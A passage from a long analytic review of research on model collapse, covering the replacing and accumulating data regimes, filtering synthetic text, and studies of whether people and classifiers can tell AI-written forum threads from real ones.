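In all these examples, each model is trained only on the output of the model before it, a regime called replacing. Shumailov and colleagues assume this throughout their mathematical analysis, as their *Author Correction* (2025) confirms. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacing with accumulating, in which the synthetic text is added to the earlier data.

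Each model is a linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of d inputs. The first model learns from T examples with human labels. It then relabels the same examples, with as much random noise as the human labels had, and the next model learns from the relabeled examples.

The noise in the human labels gives the first model an error, e₁. The labels it produces contain e₁ plus a new error, e₂. If each new batch of labels replaces the previous one, the second model's error is e₁ + e₂, the third's is e₁ + e₂ + e₃, and so on. If each new batch is added to the earlier ones, the second model averages a batch with error e₁ and a batch with error e₁ + e₂, so its error is e₁ + e₂/2. The third model's error is e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3, because each new batch is a smaller share of the data and its noise adds less to the error.

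The errors are independent and equally large on average, so their expected squares add up. With σ² for the variance of the noise, the expected squared error of the nth model is:

Replacing: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × n

Accumulating: σ²d / (T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so the error stays below 1.645 times that of the first model, however many generations there are.

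The table below shows the results for σ² = 1, d = 10 and T = 111. It includes an intermediate case from the same paper, in which each model trains only on its predecessor's output but gets as many examples as it would if data accumulated. The last column gives the error if all of those examples had human labels.

| Generation | Replacing | Replacing with growing batches | Accumulating | Same amount of human data |
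| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.150 | 0.125 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.228 | 0.146 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 | 0.001 |

In the intermediate regime, the error grows roughly with the logarithm of n, slowly but without limit. Accumulating data therefore works partly because it keeps the old data, not just because it adds more. But the accumulated data never correct the first model's error. By generation 10, the error is 17 times what it would be with the same amount of human data, which is a large loss of accuracy if the human data would otherwise have existed.

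Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, extend the result well beyond linear regression. They study maximum likelihood when each generation adds n synthetic examples to all the earlier data. They prove that the error stays small even as the human share of the data approaches zero, provided that n grows slightly with the number of generations and the family of models is well behaved. This means, roughly, that small changes in a model's parameters change its probabilities smoothly, and that the data contain enough information to tell nearby parameters apart. They think neural networks mostly meet these conditions, at least approximately.

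They also prove that some such conditions are necessary, so keeping the old data isn't a guarantee on its own. In one of their counterexamples, the first model is excellent but the next has a substantial chance of being far off, even though it still trains on all the original data. They built these cases to test the limits of the theorem, so the cases provide little evidence of how often real language models would behave this way.

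### When more text stops helping

Developers usually expect a model's error to fall predictably as they add data, a pattern known as a scaling law. *A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) examines how synthetic text changes this pattern. It ranks items of knowledge from most to least common and assumes that the frequency of item i is proportional to i^(−β), where β is greater than 1. A model trained on T₀ examples will mostly miss items rarer than about one in T₀, so its output stops at roughly rank T₀^(1/β). If β is 1.5 and T₀ is a million, the cutoff is about rank 10,000.

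A second model that trains on T examples of this output can't learn anything beyond the cut-off. Leaving out constant factors, its error is:

T^(−c) + T₀^(−c), where c = 1 − 1/β

In the example, c is 1/3 and the second term is 0.01. Increasing T from a million to a billion cuts the first term from 0.01 to 0.001, but the total never falls below 0.01. After n generations of replacing the data, with a million examples each time, the second term is n times as large.

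If people write 1% of the examples, the plateau ends and the error starts falling again at around 100 million examples, about a million of them human-written. After that, the error falls about as fast as it would with the human examples alone. This holds most clearly when each question has one right answer.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach what sounds like the opposite conclusion: synthetic data making up as little as 1% of the total can cause collapse. They again use linear regression. When there is plenty of data, the error is approximately:

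σ²d/n + p²c²

In this formula, n is the total number of examples, p is the share that are synthetic, and c² (unrelated to the c above) is the squared distance between the rule behind the synthetic labels and the true rule. The first term shrinks as n grows, but the second, p²c², doesn't. The model fits a compromise that lies a fraction p of the way from the true rule to the wrong one, and squaring that distance gives p²c².

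With p = 1% and c² = 1, which they treat as very low quality, the second term is 0.0001. If σ² is 1 and d is 100, this term adds 1% to the error at 10,000 examples and doubles the error at a million. If half the data were synthetic, the term would be 0.25, or 2,500 times larger. With 1% synthetic data, "collapse" therefore means the error stops falling only once it is already very low.

The result assumes that all the synthetic labels follow the same wrong rule, that the rule doesn't improve as the data grow, and that the synthetic share stays constant. It covers a single round of training, so it doesn't imply that models get worse with each generation. It also doesn't imply that 1% synthetic text makes a model useless. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that whether synthetic text helped or hurt in one round of training depended on the kind of text.

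The two papers by Dohmatob and colleagues are consistent because the synthetic text has a different flaw in each. In *A Tale of Tails* the text omits rare items but is otherwise correct, so a few human posts can supply what is missing. In *Strong Model Collapse* it contradicts the human data, so the model averages the two. Both could happen on a forum. If a chatbot never mentions the unusual fix, one human post can supply it. But if many machine-written posts recommend the same nonexistent setting in Larder, the invented software library, they compete with the correct answer every time a company trains on the forum.

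### What counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions, which fall into three broad groups. In the first, collapse means that error on real data rises. In the second, it means that the distribution of the output changes, for example by losing its tail of rare content or by including things that the original data never contained. In the third, it means that extra data improve the model less than scaling laws predict.

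Two teams reportedly drew opposite conclusions from the same graph, in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team counted any increase in error as collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues counted only an increase without limit.

Researchers would disagree in the same way about whether the tenth accumulating model in the table above has collapsed. Its error is 55% higher than the first model's, but later models' errors will never be much higher than that. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) uses another standard, which counts a model as collapsed if its error is much larger than it would be with the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the tenth model has collapsed badly.

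Schaeffer and colleagues think that replacing old training data with model output is unrealistic, because people keep the old data after training a model. Under conditions they consider realistic, they don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or grow without limit. They do expect models to lose some rare content, but they can't say how much or how quickly. They acknowledge that research on replacing and accumulating data mostly concerns average error, and that how each practice affects other kinds of collapse remains an open question. This is a serious gap for forums, because average error can stay low while rare content disappears.

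Summaries still often leave out the conditions. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. The rare fix is lost for good if every later model learns only from synthetic text, but not if someone has kept the original post. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) is more careful, noting that the outcome also depends on how good the first model was, how much real data remains, and how the amount of data changes.

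### Several models, and the order of loss

Most of this theory covers a single model that learns from its own output, but text on the web comes from many models. Wu and colleagues represent these models and their sources as a network, with an arrow from each source to each model that learns from it. A model that learns only from itself is unstable, but a model can learn entirely from synthetic text without collapsing if that text comes from a model with stable sources, such as natural data or a model that has stopped changing.

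In their results, however, one good source isn't enough to prevent collapse. In one of their networks, a model learns from a stable source and from a second model that trains only on its own output. Both models collapse because the second model's growing errors keep reaching the first. This analysis assumes that models train only on new data in each round instead of accumulating it. If the result carries over to forums, a bot that keeps learning from its own posts could cause problems for a company that trains on the same forum, even if the company also trains on genuine human posts.

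Research on language change has found that when each learner learns from the one before, the language drifts towards whatever learners find easiest to learn. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) apply this research to models in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*. They predict that models will lose rare forms before common ones, at a rate that depends on the logarithm of the forms' frequency, and will lose constructions that depend on the social situation before basic grammar. If so, the text could stay fluent well after it had lost much of its variety, and fluency would be a poor test of whether a forum's data were still good.

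### A forum that keeps its archive but gets few new posts

A forum that people have stopped using resembles the case where new data is added to the old data instead of replacing it, as long as the forum's old posts stay online and companies can still train on them. Its rare fixes are less likely to be lost than they would be if the old data were replaced. A model trained on a sample of the archive may miss a fix, but the post is still available for training the next model.

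Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, study almost exactly this case. In each round, they keep the existing data and add some synthetic and new human data. They also allow for temperature, a setting that determines how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. A temperature below 1 makes common answers more common than they were in the training data. Earlier work they build on showed that without new human data, a model will, with high probability, end up either giving almost the same answer every time or treating all answers as equally likely.

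Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts, of which 100 express a minority opinion, and a model writes another 1,000 posts at a temperature of 0.8. About 6% of the new posts express the minority opinion, so its share of the archive falls from 10% to 8%. The next model learns from that archive, so it produces the minority opinion even less often. After nine rounds of 1,000 posts each, the archive has 10,000 posts and the minority's share is about 3.9%, although nobody has deleted any of the original 100. At a temperature of 1, the expected share would stay at 10%.

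New human posts slow the decline and eventually stop it. If people keep writing one post for every synthetic one, and a tenth of their posts express the minority opinion, that opinion's share settles at about 6.8%. It settles at about 1.3% with one human post for every ten synthetic ones, and falls to zero with no new human posts.

Marchi and colleagues prove that a high enough ratio of human to synthetic data keeps a model close to a stable mix. They find that the required ratio is higher than earlier work implied, because that work used a distance measure that makes very different distributions over many outcomes look close together. Their ratio is too high to be a practical target. If the rarest item has a probability of one in 1,000 and the temperature is 1, it requires more than two million human posts for every synthetic one. A lower ratio can also work, as the two-opinion example shows,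 but the result suggests that rarer content needs more human data to protect it.

Even a perfect archive goes out of date. The theorems assume that the truth stays the same, and measure how much of it models retain. Suppose instead that 5% of a forum's correct answers go out of date each year and nobody posts new ones. After ten years, only about 60% would still be correct, even if every model had copied the archive without error. When version 3 of Larder comes out, the archive will have advice about version 2 and nothing about the new bugs. Generating more text from the archive won't supply the missing facts, which would have to come from people who use version 3, from its source code, or from someone testing it.

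## Experiments that train models on synthetic text

The theorems on model collapse describe bell curves, ranked lists and linear regressions, which are much simpler than language models. To see whether language models deteriorate in the same way, researchers train one, use it to generate a new dataset, train the next model on that dataset, and repeat. They usually score each model by its perplexity on text it hasn't seen. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in an even choice among 34 tokens. Many papers instead report loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of either are better.

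Most of these experiments fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further after it has already learned from a large body of text. Pretraining a model from scratch is closer to what companies do with web crawls, but it costs far more, so the experiments that do it use small models.

### Early chains of models

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, which cut its perplexity from 115 to 34. The model then read each 64-token block of the articles and generated the next 64 tokens, producing a synthetic dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model. When they kept none of the original text, they reported a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which probably means that perplexity rose by that much, given that it started at 34. When they included a random tenth of the original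 text in every generation's training data, the damage was minor. But that version also made ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original text may not be the only reason the damage was smaller.

The researchers generated text with beam search, which made collapse more likely. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it favours common phrasing, much as a low temperature does. Later models wrote more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability. They also wrote some that the first model would almost never have produced, because errors had built up along the chain.

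Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested both replacing and accumulating data on language models that they pretrained from scratch, with 9 million to 126 million parameters. Their original data was TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Even the "real" data was therefore synthetic, and the experiment measures how well a chain of models preserves a simple, uniform body of text. The table shows the losses for the smallest model.

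| Original data and temperature | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulating | Generation 4, replacing | Generation 10, replacing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the stories, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| All the stories, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| A fifth of the stories, temperature 1 | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 3.72 |
| The same fifth, three passes | 1.99 | 1.87 | 2.62 | not tested |

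When synthetic text replaced the earlier training data at each generation, perplexity tripled from about 6 to 18 in ten generations at temperature 1. At temperature 0.3 it reached about 19,000, so temperature mattered even more than the number of generations. Models given as much synthetic text as the accumulating models, but none of the original stories, still got worse, though more slowly, and their loss at generation 4 was 2.18.

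When data accumulated, the loss fell slightly, which looks better than the theory predicted. The last two rows suggest that much of this improvement came from extra training, since by generation 4 the model was training on four times as much text. Repeating the original text lowered the loss more than adding synthetic text did. A model trained three times on a fifth of the stories reached a loss of 1.99, while one trained once on those same stories and three synthetic sets of the same size reached 2.28. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly cites a finding by Kazdan and colleagues that accumulating synthetic data leaves the final model worse than one trained purely on real data.

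In a parallel experiment with photographs of faces, image models trained on accumulated data kept broad features such as gender but seemed to stop generating glasses and accessories.

Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, measured variety instead of average error. They fine-tuned OPT-350M for six rounds on three writing tasks: news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. Only the first round used training data written by people. Over the rounds, the output became less varied in its words, meanings and sentence structures, especially in the more creative tasks.

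One of their examples also shows how false details enter the chain. A real abstract described a system for translating between Chinese and Japanese. Given the abstract's opening, the first model wrote that the system handled Chinese, Japanese and German, each paired with English. The false version reads well, and a later model cannot detect the error. By the third round, the model was pairing German with French.

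### Mixing synthetic and human text

These chains are useful for studying the mechanism, but developers who use synthetic text usually mix it with human text on purpose. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* is the largest study here to test such mixtures. Its researchers, mostly at Meta, pretrained more than 1,000 models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The human text came from an unfiltered web crawl. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters produced the synthetic text by rewriting pages from the crawl, as clean prose or as questions and answers, and by writing new textbook chapters from keywords.

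A model trained on one part rewritten text and two parts ordinary web text needed only a fifth to a tenth as much training to reach the same loss as one trained on web text alone, at least with large amounts of data. Rewritten text on its own was no better than web text, and textbooks on their own were clearly worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two-thirds did not. The best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%, while the best share of textbooks was often below 5% in the smaller runs.

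The source of the content may explain the difference. A rewritten page keeps information from its human author, while the textbook chapters drew only on what the Mistral model had learned. The exam questions that the developers of Olmo 3 made from Reddit discussions are similar to the rewritten pages. A chatbot's answer to a new forum question is more like a textbook chapter, unless the chatbot looked something up or tested its answer. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) also starts from existing text, turning documents from pretraining data into synthetic material for mathematical reasoning.

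Synthetic text from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was better training material than text from one with 3 billion, but a 70-billion-parameter version brought no further improvement and did worse at clean rewriting.

These results count against the idea that any synthetic text ruins a model, but they don't settle what happens to forum data. The web text was unfiltered, so some of the benefit may have come from cleaning up bad pages. Unlike a company crawling a forum, the researchers chose the synthetic text and knew how much of it there was. They also tested only one generation and measured average loss on general English text, which would hardly change if a few thousand rare fixes disappeared.

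### Losses that an average can hide

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* predicted that rare forms and socially dependent constructions would disappear first, and tested those predictions. Guo and colleagues started with 50,000 human-written passages from The Pile and ran chains of ten generations with two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Mistral. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on 50,000 passages that the previous model had written. They ran every condition five times.

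Of the 50 kinds of sentence construction tracked in the Llama 2 chains, the rarest quarter had kept only 32% of its original entropy, a measure of variety, by the tenth generation, while the most common quarter had kept 88%. Constructions that depend on the conversation, such as rhetorical questions, lasted 4.2 generations on average, compared with 8.7 for basic grammatical patterns. Irregular verb forms declined by 43%, and "wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation.

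Some scores rose before they fell. On a test of whether a model can apply known grammar to new combinations of words, accuracy rose from 34% to 39% over the first three generations, then fell to 21% by the tenth. A developer who checked after three generations would have concluded that training on synthetic text was helping. A related measure also rose and then fell, even when the chain started from artificially regular text, so the early improvement wasn't just the removal of noise.

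A model's bias can also change while its other scores look good. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written professional biographies. They then gave the model the first 30 tokens of each biography and had it generate the rest, so about half of the new text was synthetic. They trained the model further on that text and repeated the process for five rounds.

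A gap score measured bias by comparing how often the model correctly identified the professions of men and of women. The score rose from 13.2 to 15.8 in the first round, while the model's score on the MMLU exam barely changed. By the fifth round the gap was 19.4. The changes followed existing stereotypes, with the model getting relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors.

Proskurina and colleagues present rising bias as an early warning because it appeared while perplexity was still improving, from 16.1 to 10.6. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement mainly shows that the text was becoming more predictable. The model had also become less capable by the end, with its MMLU score falling from 42.1 to 32.1. Bias didn't keep rising in every setup. When the model saw three sample biographies and wrote complete new ones, the bias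 gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and ended at 13.5, close to where it began. The smaller gap is little sign of recovery, because by then the model was doing no better on MMLU than random guessing.

### What a filter can and can't do

Filtering out bad synthetic text before training changes what the next model learns. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time, and a filter accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 correct ones and 6 wrong ones, so about 86% of the new training data is correct. If the filter instead accepts 80% of both kinds, it shrinks the dataset but leaves it 40% correct.

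Guo and colleagues saw this difference in their ten-generation chains. Keeping a random 70% of the passages was no better than keeping them all, but keeping the 70% that a larger model scored as most consistent and informative left accuracy on the grammar test at 41% instead of 21%. The loss of irregular verbs also slowed, to 15%. Part of that benefit may have come from the larger model's knowledge, although they found the effect again with an evaluator from a different model family.

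Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, compared filters on four programming models. In each of five rounds, a model wrote programs, a filter chose 5,000 samples, and the model trained on them. Some filters were external, checking either that a program compiled or that it was long enough and not too repetitive. Others used the model's own judgement of its programs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first try in two programming tests, first HumanEval+ and then MBPP+. For each kind of filter, it shows the version that did best on HumanEval+.

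| Model | Start | No filter | External filter | Model's own judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.1 / 29.4 | 7.3 / 1.9 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 10.4 / 5.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.5 billion | 37.2 / 58.2 | 4.3 / 8.2 | 9.8 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 7.1 |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4 / 49.2 | 10.4 / 17.2 | 9.2 / 9.8 | 12.2 / 6.6 |
| Code Llama, 7 billion | 28.7 / 38.8 | 13.4 / 21.4 | 17.1 / 9.0 | 13.4 / 17.5 |

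Every model ended far below its starting point. The comparison is with the original model, so some of the decline may come from narrow fine-tuning itself and would have happened with human-written programs too.

Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs external verification. Their theoretical reason is good. If a model gives roughly the same score to everything it writes, its own judgement is no use as a filter, as in the example where 80% of both kinds pass. In their clearest case, the model's scores for its own programs rose while the programs got worse. Their results support the conclusion less well than the theory does. On HumanEval+, filtering by the model's own judgement worked better than the external filters for three of the four models. On MBPP+, the StarCoder2 and Code Llama runs in the table did best with no filter.

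The external filters were also weak. With Qwen2.5-Coder, the compilation check raised the share of accepted programs that ran from 33% to 90%, but a program can run and still give the wrong answer. A filter that tested the answers would be much stronger. Developers can build such filters for programming by running each program on cases with known results, and for mathematics by comparing final answers or having a computer check every step of a proof.

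Some claims on forums can be tested in the same way. When Ines lost her data because the clock went back, someone could have installed Larder, changed the clock and confirmed the fault. It is much harder to check a member's claim that Larder worked well for two years and then slowed down under heavy use, or that its developers ignore bug reports. A filter can tell whether such a comment is clear and plausible, but an invented experience can be both. On a busy forum, other members do part of the checking, because those who had the same trouble confirm it and those who had no such trouble object, but this check is lost when the members leave.

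Even the best filter can only select from the texts it receives, so it cannot restore a rare fix that no model generates.

### Can synthetic replies stand in for forum members?

Checking is even harder when the aim is to imitate people, because the only correct answer is what a particular person really said. *HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Stanford University, trains models to respond as individual users would. The team first spent about a month trying to use synthetic responses, then assembled 216,000 real ones from 26,000 people. About 46,000 of these were by Reddit users discussing personal problems such as family conflicts.

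Wu and Khatua's blog post *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* describes the one of these experiments that comes closest to the loop in which models that imitate users learn from synthetic text. They trained one model on 10,000 synthetic responses and another on about 10,000 real ones, using the same reinforcement learning method and the same amount of computing. The method rewarded each model for writing responses similar in meaning to those in its data. The reward rose steadily for the model trained on synthetic data but barely moved for the one trained on real data.

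The researchers attribute the difference to how predictable each kind of response was. They measured the probability that Qwen3-8B, which had not been trained on either dataset, assigned to the responses. Responses from GPT-4o-mini, a different company's model, were about as predictable to Qwen3-8B as its own. Human responses were less probable overall and varied much more in probability. The model trained on synthetic data therefore had an easy task, because the text was close to what it would have written anyway.

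The model's replies to a Reddit post asking whether politics and social media were ruining people's lives lacked the variety of real users' replies. It gave a balanced answer to a simple prompt and picked a side when prompted more carefully, but then its reasons were very similar across many attempts. Real users mocked the post, wrote about their feelings, or analysed why Reddit was becoming more political. One replied that ignoring politics is a privilege many people don't have.

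The test doesn't directly show how a simulator trained on synthetic responses would do with real users. Wu and Khatua think the improvement probably wouldn't carry over, but they base this on the training reward. They also leave open the possibility that more varied prompts, or a small amount of real data as a seed, could make synthetic responses more useful.

Real data alone was not enough either. In the main HumanLM experiments, another language model scored how well simulated responses matched the real ones on qualities such as opinion and emotion. Qwen3-8B averaged 9.5 out of 100 before any training. Training it to copy the real responses word for word lowered the score to 6.5, and standard reinforcement learning raised it only to 10.3. HumanLM reached 13.2 by also training the model to work out a person's beliefs, goals and feelings before writing. All these scores are low, which suggests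 that models still have a lot to learn from real discussions.

If a company short of forum data trains on synthetic threads, its training results may look better without its simulated users becoming any more like real ones. Using several chatbots to write the threads might not help much if their text is as similar as GPT-4o-mini's and Qwen's. The long-term effects are uncertain. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) notes that little work has examined models deliberately trained on one another's data.

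### Real web crawls and missing posts

All of these experiments use synthetic text that researchers generated for the purpose. Synthetic text on the real web differs because people edit it, choose what to post and delete some of it later. A more direct test is to train identical models on web pages collected before and after ChatGPT's release.

In 2024, Hugging Face tested the crawls in FineWeb, its open collection of web text, by training two models with 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens from each crawl. The latest crawls contained far more phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "rich tapestry", yet the models trained on them performed well. The team concluded only that synthetic text didn't seem to do drastic harm in training runs of that size. Crawls differ in many other ways, including which sites they cover, so the good results don't show that the synthetic text helped. The results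 also reflect the web as it was in early 2024.

A more recent study also found no harm. Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, fine-tuned models on contaminated collections of text and saw no loss of accuracy that they could attribute to the contamination. Their experiments were small, as they stress, so this is weak evidence. They also warn that a developer who removes more text than is actually synthetic may do damage by discarding good human writing.

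Both studies test whether adding synthetic text does harm. The evidence on whether models also suffer when people write fewer forum posts is indirect. The Olmo 3 trial showed that questions made from Reddit discussions can improve a model, but it did not measure how much a model loses when new posts stop and the old ones remain available.

Comparing a model's accuracy on widely discussed and rarely discussed software would not isolate the effect of forum discussion. Obscure software usually also has fewer users, less public code and thinner documentation, and any of these could explain a lower score. A fairer test would take a library with plenty of recent forum discussion, train two models that differ only in whether they see it, and test both on problems that users reported after a new version came out. Researchers would need to test the models with and without access to the source code,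 which might make up for the missing discussion. None of the experiments above does this, so they don't measure how missing forum posts affect a model's accuracy.

Language models kept improving through 2026 while synthetic text spread across the web, so the harm from contamination can't have outweighed the gains from developers' other work, such as better training methods, more careful data selection and the use of problems with checkable answers. Contamination may still have slowed progress, because a model trained on a cleaner web with busier forums might have been better. Progress in mathematics or programming, where a machine can check the work, is also weak evidence of whether models still know the things that only a few forum members ever reported.

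## Experiments on whether models can pass for forum users, and how people respond

Experiments on people test whether they recognise synthetic text in a discussion and whether they still want to take part once it is there. Most are recognition tests, in which volunteers see a real thread beside a generated one and try to identify the real one. Only a few researchers have put AI into live discussions and measured how the participants reacted.

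### Filling a forum before anyone has joined

Designers of online communities often discover flaws in their rules only after members have caused trouble. *Social Simulacra* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2022) used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, to invent the members and their discussions in advance. The designer writes down the community's purpose, its rules and about ten sample members, such as "a tennis fan rooting for Roger Federer". GPT-3 extends the list to a thousand. To produce a post, the program gives the model one member's description along with the purpose and rules, and has it write what that person would post. It then adds replies one at a time, up to a limit of about eight. The designer can also add a troll to a thread, or generate the same thread several times to see how else it might go.

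Sixteen designers tried the tool and found problems they had missed, such as Russian trolls changing the tone of a community about international affairs. A thread only has to be plausible to reveal such problems, and Park and colleagues don't claim to predict what real members would say.

To test whether generated threads could pass for real ones, researchers used GPT-3 to recreate 50 Reddit communities that had opened after the model's release, so it couldn't have memorised their threads. Fifty people compared real threads with generated ones and picked the wrong one 41% of the time. When the model wasn't given the community's purpose and rules, a separate group of readers was wrong only 21% of the time.

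The study also tested imitations written by people. For each community, ten paid strangers took turns adding to a shared document, given only the community's purpose and rules. Readers mistook the result for a real thread 32% of the time, less often than they mistook GPT-3's. This is a weak comparison, because outdoing people who had no reason to care about the subject is much easier than matching the community's members. Some later descriptions confuse the two comparisons. *The Collective Turing Test*, a 2025 follow-up, describes the paid strangers' text as the human-written text in the main test, but according to Park and colleagues' account of their method, every pair included a real thread.

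### Real threads beside generated ones

That follow-up, by Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), controlled more of what readers could see. They took Reddit threads from December 2023, too recent to be in the models' training data, and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B write a replacement for every comment. They kept the usernames, the order of replies and the approximate length of each comment the same, so readers could identify a generated thread only by its wording. The prompt told the models to behave like Reddit users, without assigning them personalities or showing them examples. Each participant judged six pairs of threads, each one to 16 comments long, on subjects such as food, relationships and sport.

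After the researchers removed people who had failed attention checks, 203 participants and 1,205 judgements remained. Participants mistook the generated thread for the real one 39% of the time. They identified the real thread in 56% of pairs when Llama 3 had written the other one, and in 66% when GPT-4o had.

Each pair contains exactly one real thread, so random guessing is right half the time, and the 56% for Llama 3 doesn't mean that people recognised the real thread in most pairs. If a reader recognises the real thread in a share r of pairs and guesses in the rest, the share of correct answers is r + (1 − r)/2, so r = 2 × (share correct) − 1. For Llama 3, r is 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12, or about one pair in eight. Real judgements don't divide so neatly into recognition and guessing, but the calculation gives a better sense of scale than the raw percentages.

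| Text beside the real thread | Correct answers | Pairs truly recognised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3, full method (Park and colleagues) | 59% | 18% |
| GPT-3 without the community's purpose and rules | 79% | 58% |
| Paid strangers (Park and colleagues) | 68% | 36% |
| Llama 3 70B (Bouleimen and colleagues) | 56% | 12% |
| GPT-4o (Bouleimen and colleagues) | 66% | 32% |

Bouleimen and colleagues point out that 39% exceeds the 30% error rate traditionally associated with passing the Turing test. But random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time in this design, so 30% is a low bar.

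They also asked participants how they had spotted the AI, and analysed the answers of the 58 who did best. In the paper's table, nearly half mentioned stiff or overly polished language, but the text gives that figure for a lack of humour and sarcasm. About a fifth mentioned missing typos and slang, and another fifth said the commenters lacked personality or agreed with each other too much. Some complained that the AI comments were too long, even though the models had instructions to match the length of the real ones. Bouleimen and colleagues suspect the models packed less information into the same number of words.

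Both models date from 2024, and the researchers generated all the threads that December. Developers have released several generations of models since, so 56% and 66% are results for older models. Newer models may not be harder to spot, since training a model to be a better assistant doesn't necessarily make it sound more like a Reddit user. GPT-4o, a polished commercial chatbot model, was easier to spot than Llama 3.

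Participants in the test also knew that one of the threads was synthetic and had a real one to compare it with. Somebody scrolling through a forum has neither advantage and would probably miss more synthetic threads. A regular member, however, knows how the others write and can reply to a suspicious comment. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), people held live group chats with a mix of humans and AI agents, then judged which were human and which were AI. They were right 72% of the time, and the AI agents' messages were much longer than people's.

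### What software can pick up

Software may detect differences that readers miss. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used software instead of human judges. Nine openly available models wrote replies imitating particular users on X, Bluesky and Reddit. The researchers then trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and synthetic replies, so chance was again 50%. When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time. After the researchers had done all they could to make the replies more human, it was still right 70–80% of the time.

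Models were more convincing when shown ten of the user's own replies or relevant earlier posts. A written description of the user's personality made almost no difference, and neither did model size. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters was no more convincing than one with 8 billion. Models without the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant were the hardest to detect, which fits the difference between GPT-4o and Llama 3 in the human test.

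The comparison favoured software over people. Bouleimen's participants judged six pairs each without training, while the Reddit classifier was trained on thousands of labelled replies, half of them from the model it had to detect. The prompt also asked the models for a single sentence, while human users had no such limit, so length may have given some replies away. Moderators don't know which model or prompt produced a suspicious post, so they should expect accuracy well below 80%.

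The more important result for user simulation is that sounding like a person conflicts with saying what that person said. Pagan and colleagues had the models write 20 candidate replies to each message. One program picked the candidate that seemed most human, and another picked the one closest in meaning to the user's actual reply. They chose the same candidate only 5–10% of the time, when chance would give 5%. On Reddit, the median similarity in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical, was 0.36 for replies chosen for meaning and 0.19 for those chosen to seem human. A low score doesn't make a reply implausible, because a person could have answered in many ways, but it does mean that a convincing imitation of a user is poor evidence of that user's opinion.

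### Too much agreement

In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations*, Cirulli, Cimini and Palermo (2025) took threads from the main Reddit communities supporting Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton in 2016 and removed the last comment from each. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the user's comments from the year before and had it write the missing comment as that user would. About 22% of the users in the Trump community and 11% in the Clinton community had a history of opposing its candidate, but almost none of the generated comments expressed opposition.

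The researchers then gave the model invented histories instead of real ones. A history of support produced supportive comments more than half the time, while a history of fierce opposition produced opposing comments less than 30% of the time. The study's design may partly explain this. The invented Trump supporter says that the country needs him "back", although the threads are from 2016, and such anachronisms could have confused the model. GPT-4 also classified the comments as supportive, neutral or opposed. But the shortage of dissent also appeared with the real histories, which didn't contain these anachronisms.

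Cirulli and colleagues describe the generated comments as indistinguishable from real ones by manual inspection, but they inspected random samples themselves and did not run a controlled test. When they converted the comments into numerical representations of meaning and plotted them, real and generated comments formed clearly separate clusters.

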